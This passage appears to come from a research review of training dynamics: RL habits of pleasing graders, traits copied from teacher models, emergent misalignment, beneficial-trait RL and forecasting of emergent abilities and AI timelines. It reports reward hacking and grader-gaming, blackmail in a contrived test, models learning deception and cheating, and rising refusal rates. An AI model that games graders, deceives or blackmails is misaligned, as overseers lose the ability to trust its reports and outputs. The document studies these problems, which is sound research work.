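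If RL does produce this habit, more training of the same kind may not remove it. Developers usually correct a wrong goal by adding cases where it earns a low reward, but a model that correctly anticipates each new grader earns a high reward in those cases too. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that the habit does not always show in the text. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during RL and found signs of attention to grading in about 5% of sampled attempts, including some where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

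### Traits copied from a teacher

Supervised fine-tuning, like RL, can produce unplanned traits. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), an informal report from Google DeepMind, studies three traits that Google's Gemini model showed after supervised fine-tuning alone: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the current date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

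Deleting the training examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove it. The researchers compared Gemini's training with Olmo's and found that the date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher, the model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher write the answers removed these traits, while deleting the questions did not. The remaining examples evidently still carried the traits, and the new teacher's answers seem to have counteracted them. Negative emotion depended less on the choice of teacher.

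Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the examples pass the traits on. A filter may miss mild versions of the traits. Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's unrelated text, provided that both models started from the same parameters. Either would matter for reasoning traces, since developers select these mainly for their value in solving problems and often generate hundreds of thousands of them with a single teacher.

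### Why some traits spread during RL

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics to predict how behaviours change during RL. It uses two measurements from before RL begins: how common a behaviour is, and its selective advantage g. The advantage is the difference between the average reward for attempts with the behaviour and the average for attempts without it, in standard deviations of the rewards within a group. In its simplest form, an equation of this kind is

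change in log-odds per batch = learning constant × g

With a learning constant of 0.02, 500 batches would have these effects:

| Share of attempts before RL | Advantage g | Share after 500 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.5 | 60% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 20% | −0.5 | 0.2% |

RL can therefore make a behaviour common even if it was rare after fine-tuning, or nearly eliminate one that was common. The Beam developers found that the fine-tuned model gave some indication of how it would behave after RL, but that adding the advantage made the forecasts more accurate. They fitted the learning constant to a single run and compared the predicted gains in reward with the actual gains across 318 runs. With the same constant, the equation also predicted whether a form of misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. However, it can only forecast behaviours that someone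 has thought to measure, and an advantage may change during training as the model gets better at one approach than at another.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) sets out a more general framework, trait selection decomposition. It divides the change in how often a trait appears during RL into separate training pressures and measures each one. Developers could then act on the pressure that makes an unwanted trait more common, rather than penalise the trait after it appears. The researchers tested the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

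The variety of training tasks may also affect which traits spread. Højmark and colleagues expect further RL to make models rely more on pleasing the grader, because that strategy scores well across many kinds of task. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100,000 attempts. Dividing them among 10 kinds of task gives the model 10,000 attempts at each, which is plenty for learning tricks specific to that task, while dividing them among 1,000 kinds gives it only 100 at each. But if working out what the grader checks is useful on every task, and practice on one task carries over to the others, the model gets 100,000 attempts' worth of practice at it in both cases.

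This would be a problem for developers, who usually add variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks. The argument holds only if the strategy already appears in some attempts and earns more reward than the alternatives. It also applies to any other widely useful habit, such as checking a calculation, so variety doesn't favour unwanted traits in particular.

### Rewarding good behaviour directly

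If traits can spread beyond the tasks that RL trains on, developers can try to spread good ones. Earlier research had found that harmful traits can spread, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start to give harmful advice and deceive people. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that good traits can spread too.

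They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, and had a language model write realistic conversations that test them in 12 areas of life. In one, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier is real. The reward depends on criteria such as withdrawing the claim clearly and not inventing another source. These conversations made up 5% of one model's RL data, and the rest was ordinary. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of compute on ordinary RL data alone.

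The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, cheating, safety and health, among other subjects. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Reasoning scores also rose, from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA-Diamond and from 23.4% to 30.5% on a test of realistic software engineering.

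Two further runs tested whether the model was only applying lessons from similar conversations. In one, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks designed to elicit cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the other, the researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of the 10 evaluations they checked improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits, so the improvement came from the reward rather than the subject matter.

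The trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. A prompt that told the models to give poor medical guidance lowered the comparison model's average score from 0.40 to 0.14, but lowered the trained model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. Both responded equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful guidance. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trained model again worsened less, but the comparison this time was with a model that had not gone through any RL, so RL of any kind might have given the same protection.

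As the model improved, its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain all of the gains, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. The model might also behave better when it recognises a test. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, but the average gain was 3.6 points, well below the overall figure.

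OpenAI has not released the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own version from open models and tasks for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). With 100 steps of GRPO, they reproduced the main results on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, including better scores in areas the training left out and more resistance to harmful prompts. The effects were much weaker on two newer models. They suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach these models much, and that the models already behaved well, leaving little room for improvement.

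## How far can developers predict which abilities will appear next?

Training a large model takes months and costs a great deal, so developers want to know beforehand what it will be able to do. They can forecast its pretraining loss, the average penalty on its next-token predictions, well. Forecasting a particular ability is much harder. In 2022, Wei and colleagues made unpredictability part of their definition of an emergent ability, and researchers have argued since then about whether sudden jumps in ability are real and whether anyone can predict them.

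### Smooth loss and sudden jumps

Among models that share a training recipe, the loss falls along a smooth curve as the models grow. The simplest form of this scaling law is

loss = (c / N)^a

Here N is the number of parameters, and researchers fit the constants c and a to small models. With a = 0.08, for example, every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^−0.08, or about 0.83. Developers can then estimate the loss of a much larger model from a few small training runs.

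Scores on particular tasks can be hard to predict. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives an example from a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A developer who had only the two smaller models would probably not have predicted the third score.

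### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

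| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the all-or-nothing score stays close to zero for much of that progress and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

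It also fits the three-digit additions. If each answer has three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. For each doubling in model size, the whole-answer score rose by 6 points between the first two models and by 19 points between the last two. The accuracy per digit rose by 19 points and then by 13, so it did not suddenly accelerate.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. All-or-nothing scores jumped as the models got larger, but when the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the models improved smoothly. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score. A short test easily misses this, because a model that solves 0.1% of problems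 has an 82% chance of solving none in a test of 200.

The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified there were scored either by an exact match with the right answer or by whether the option the model rated most likely in a multiple-choice question was right. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those two methods. More convincing evidence comes from tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump in performance, which disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities that the models gave to each option. The researchers also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

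### Replies to the scoring argument

The argument shows that smooth progress can look like a jump, but some jumps may still be real. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

The all-or-nothing score is also often the one people care about, since a program with one wrong token may not run. A smoother measure helps forecasters only if they know beforehand which one to use. Accuracy per digit is an obvious choice for addition, but a proof that could take many forms has no fixed list of right tokens to count.

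In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether sudden jumps in ability still appear when the scoring method changes. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they were small models trained for a long time or large ones trained briefly. On eight of the 12 test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered school and professional exams and grade-school mathematics in both languages, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

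For the two exam sets, the researchers also measured the probability that a model assigned to the right option. This continuous measure also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2.

A second continuous measure, the Brier score, gave a less clear result. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. The score was already falling before the threshold, but Du and colleagues point out that it can fall without the model getting better at identifying the right answer. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average score of 1.5. Its score would fall to 0.75 if it only learned to give each option 25%.

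The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so developers can't use it as a general threshold. The finding does explain why the model size at which an ability appears keeps shifting. A small model with better or longer training can reach the same loss as a large one and gain the same ability. However, the continuous measures cover only multiple-choice exams, so they don't show whether the jump in mathematics resulted from how the answers were scored.

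Krakauer and colleagues object to how the debate defines emergence. They argue that in physics and biology, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that it can be described more simply, which need not happen suddenly. They therefore consider a jump in a score weak evidence of emergence and think researchers should look for new structure inside the network.

### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning smaller models

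If every available model scores no better than chance on a task, developers have no trend to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows that fine-tuning can create one. A model that fails a task when it sees a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Fine-tuning therefore makes the jump above chance appear in weaker models, and using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

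The method extrapolates from this shift. Suppose that, after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, models begin to beat chance once their pretraining loss is below 2.40. With 500 examples they need a loss below 2.25, and with 50 examples below 2.10. Each tenfold cut in the number of examples lowers the required loss by 0.15. Extending the pattern to 5 examples, about as many as fit in an ordinary prompt, gives 1.95. Developers would therefore predict that models with a loss below 1.95 will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

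Snell and colleagues used a slightly more flexible formula:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here E is the loss at which the jump begins, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. They fitted it to checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the loss at which the jump really began. To see how far ahead the method worked, the researchers then left out the more capable checkpoints:

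| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice knowledge) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday questions) | 1.9 |

These are the best cases. On GSM8K, a forecast from intermediate checkpoints failed, although one from earlier checkpoints had succeeded. An error of 0.1 in loss can also be large in practice. In another experiment, with Meta's Llama 2 models on difficult programming problems, the researchers predicted a jump at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta never trained such a model.

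Forecasts can reach much further for tasks on which models have already begun to improve. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI, which predicted one of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Their own method also needs a training set for the task, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. It may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

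### Chance and the random seed

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. These small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

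At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had not. As model size increased, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched suddenly from failure to success.

A gradual rise in the chance of learning a skill can look like a threshold when a developer trains only one model at each size. Suppose the chance is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. The most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a jump between the second size and the third. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds may shift the jump one size earlier or later.

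The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured each one by its penalty on the worst token of the answer. Because that measure is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring did not create the groups. Highly successful models appeared only once the network had at least three layers, a true threshold well below the size at which most models succeeded.

Repeating full language-model training dozens of times would be too expensive, so for larger models the researchers simulated it. They replaced part of the top of a Qwen model with random parameters and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mix. When the questions made up 10% of the text, the half-billion-parameter models again fell into two groups, one scoring close to 0% and the other 25% or more. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25% or better. Guessing among four options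 gives 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required form. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning a format than about learning to reason.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares complete training runs of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as writing 9 after seeing the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. Models of the same size learned this at different points in training, and some of the small ones never did. All ten models at 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

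The researchers traced the jump to attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. Just before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly, but just after it, one focused on the preceding token and another on the token to be copied. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance. They chose the heads that had the largest effect on the same prompt, which favours a positive result, but the intervention is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. The shift in attention is also the kind of internal change that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

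### A warning sign inside the model

If a jump in ability depends on parts that form in sequence, the first part might give warning of the rest. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested this for induction, the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. For example, after "A B … A", the model predicts "B". Earlier research had shown that induction relies on a previous-token head, an attention head that looks at the token before the current one, and this head forms first.

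Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Models that formed the previous-token head earlier also tended to acquire induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to induction. Training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, by which time the jump in induction had practically begun.

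The rule predicts that induction will appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the head forms. Howe fixed the rule before testing it on 20 new models. It was right for all 10 models with a different width and for 9 of the 10 trained on a different artificial language. The benefit is modest because the original models did not differ much. Guessing 6,525 steps for every original model would have been off by at most 875 steps, compared with about 150 for the rule.

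Across 80 runs, the head formed after about 84% of the time it took for induction to appear. By this rule, if the head forms at step 5,000, induction should appear at about step 5,930. The proportion worked better than a fixed number of steps, which did not work in general. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the head forming and induction appearing.

False alarms are the harder problem. In one test, Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction, and prevented the models from learning induction. The attention head that attends to the previous token still formed in all 10 models, so the warning based on it was wrong every time. A rule that also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour gave no false alarms, but designing it took detailed knowledge of how induction works. Researchers have no comparable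 account of how a model learns to find a proof or plan a long project. Howe also limits the claim to small models and to abilities with known precursors.

### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

RL seemed less predictable than pretraining, because small differences in the method can decide whether a run keeps improving or collapses. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a reliable pattern. They described a run with the curve

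R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the amount of RL compute, and R(C) is the average score after that much training. R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. At 2,000 GPU-hours, the fraction is 0.4/2 = 0.2, so the score is 40%. Other points on the curve are:

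| GPU-hours | Score on the curve | Straight-line forecast from the first two rows |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 52% |
| 32,000 | 58% | 64% |

Each fourfold increase in compute adds 12 points up to 8,000 GPU-hours, but the next one adds less than 6. A developer who saw only the early gains could easily expect them to continue, and that straight-line forecast would end up above the ceiling. Several formulas may therefore fit the early part of a run equally well but give different forecasts for the rest.

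Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000, leaving out the initial 1,500, and the later results followed it closely. The curve's ceiling was 64.5%, and the actual scores levelled off at about 65%. When they fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the same results, its ceiling was 100%. They also used the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger Llama 4 model's run to predict its results up to 45,000.

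These forecasts cover a factor of two or three in compute and were made late in a run, when the curve was flattening and there was less change left to predict. They were also forecasts of scores on problems held back from the training set. Scores on AIME 2024 rose along with scores on the held-out problems, but the researchers did not try to predict scores on unfamiliar tests. In runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the score on held-out problems kept rising.

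The curve also describes only one fixed method. The researchers compared several methods and found that their ceilings differed, and that a method that was ahead early could end up behind. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Their original method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a smooth curve fitted before that point would not have predicted this.

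Cheng and colleagues tried the same approach on tests outside the training set. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two RL runs with Qwen3-14B, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less so for programming and planning. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the kind of straight-line forecast shown in the table, while the run that also included programming problems levelled off. The straight-line formula and the one that levels off had fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the early results which would hold.

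### From pretraining loss to results after RL

Ideally, a developer could predict the result of RL before it starts. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), using chess because many complete training runs were feasible and a program could check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in records of human games, then to imitate written-out lines of play, and finally to solve chess puzzles using GRPO. A model received the reward only if every move of its solution was right.

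The researchers compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. For a given amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 in magnitude at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. Pretraining loss predicted the score after a lot of RL better than it predicted the score just before RL. This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that a model's score before RL poorly predicts how much it can improve.

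More pretraining data also made models improve faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combined the two effects in one formula:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref. The second adds g points for every tenfold increase in compute beyond C_ref, and g grows with pretraining data and, more weakly, with model size. The formula assumes a straight line because few of the runs were long enough for scores to level off. It became unreliable on easy puzzles, where the stronger models neared the maximum score.

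The formula can help developers divide compute between pretraining and RL. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. When compute was limited, more pretraining helped more than RL, because RL achieved little from a weak starting point. This advice applies when a model gets one attempt at each puzzle. When the larger models had 16 attempts, RL hardly improved their scores, and further pretraining often helped more.

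To check this outside chess, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and took 14 checkpoints, after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. As in chess, checkpoints with lower loss ended up with higher scores, and those with more pretraining improved faster. All 14 came from a single run, in which the loss fell as the token count rose, so this check can't separate the effect of loss from that of token count. It also doesn't show that loss would predict the results of models trained on different text. OctoThinker's experiments suggest that it might not, since the same Llama model responded very differently to RL depending on which of two mathematical corpora it had been trained on beforehand.

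Although the average was predictable, RL affected individual puzzles quite differently. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that started with a probability below 5%, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead.

### Averages and individual skills

A model's average score across many skills is easier to predict than whether it has any one of them. Suppose a test covers 1,000 skills, and a model of a certain size has a 50% chance of having learned each one. If the skills are independent, its average score will nearly always be between 47% and 53%, but a guess about any particular skill will be wrong half the time. Real averages are less steady because real skills depend on one another. Even so, Cheng and colleagues found that scores on individual tests were more erratic than the average over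 all of them.

Developers can therefore forecast the loss well, and average scores on familiar tasks fairly well, as long as the training method stays the same. Forecasting a particular skill takes much more preparation. Snell and colleagues needed a training set for the skill, and Howe needed to know how the skill forms inside the network. A developer may have neither the training set nor that knowledge for an unfamiliar task.

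Unplanned traits are harder still to predict, because a reward curve doesn't show how the model earns its reward. Two runs could follow the same curve while one model learns to solve problems and the other learns to score well with the grader without solving them. Even the Beam developers' equation covers only traits that someone has thought to measure.

### Forecasts by people

A scaling curve assumes a fixed training recipe, but forecasting the best score in the whole field also requires anticipating new recipes. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025 (*AI Forecasting Two Years In*, 2023). For June 2022, the central forecast for MATH was about 13%, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails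 of the forecasts, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

The forecasting error on MATH came mostly from changes in method. The PaLM model from which Google built Minerva scored only 8.8%, which would not have surprised the forecasters. The rest of Minerva's score came from further training on technical text and a vote among 64 answers, and a curve fitted to earlier models would not have accounted for either step.

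Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year, made in July 2022, were much more accurate. The 2023 result for MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of the forecast, so progress was slightly slower than Steinhardt expected. The result for MMLU, 86.4%, was at the 66th percentile. The comparison for MATH depends partly on which result is used, since the OpenAI research behind the 69.6% also reached 78.2% when a reward model chose from many more solutions.

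Forecasters were underestimating progress again in 2026. *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions for the year that its writer had published in mid-January. By early March, the prediction for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked too cautious. Another prediction was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of specialised theorems, the writer first judged this prediction wrong, then decided on closer inspection that the case was more ambiguous. Vague questions like this one make forecasts hard to score even when progress is obvious.

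In November 2026, several forecasters changed their predictions of when much more general abilities would appear. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecasters who wrote the update all now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed.

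Others drew a different conclusion from the same year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Google DeepMind's internal index of its models' capability had risen at a constant rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). The laboratory reported no significant acceleration of its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave AI more of the credit. He called its help in building successor models a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster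 Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

An index that combines many tasks can rise at a constant rate while individual abilities arrive at irregular times, so a steady index is compatible with a series of surprising results in mathematics. Patel and DeepMind were also measuring different things. Patel's forecast assumes that what happened in mathematics will happen in other fields, and the index's steady rise so far can't show whether it will.
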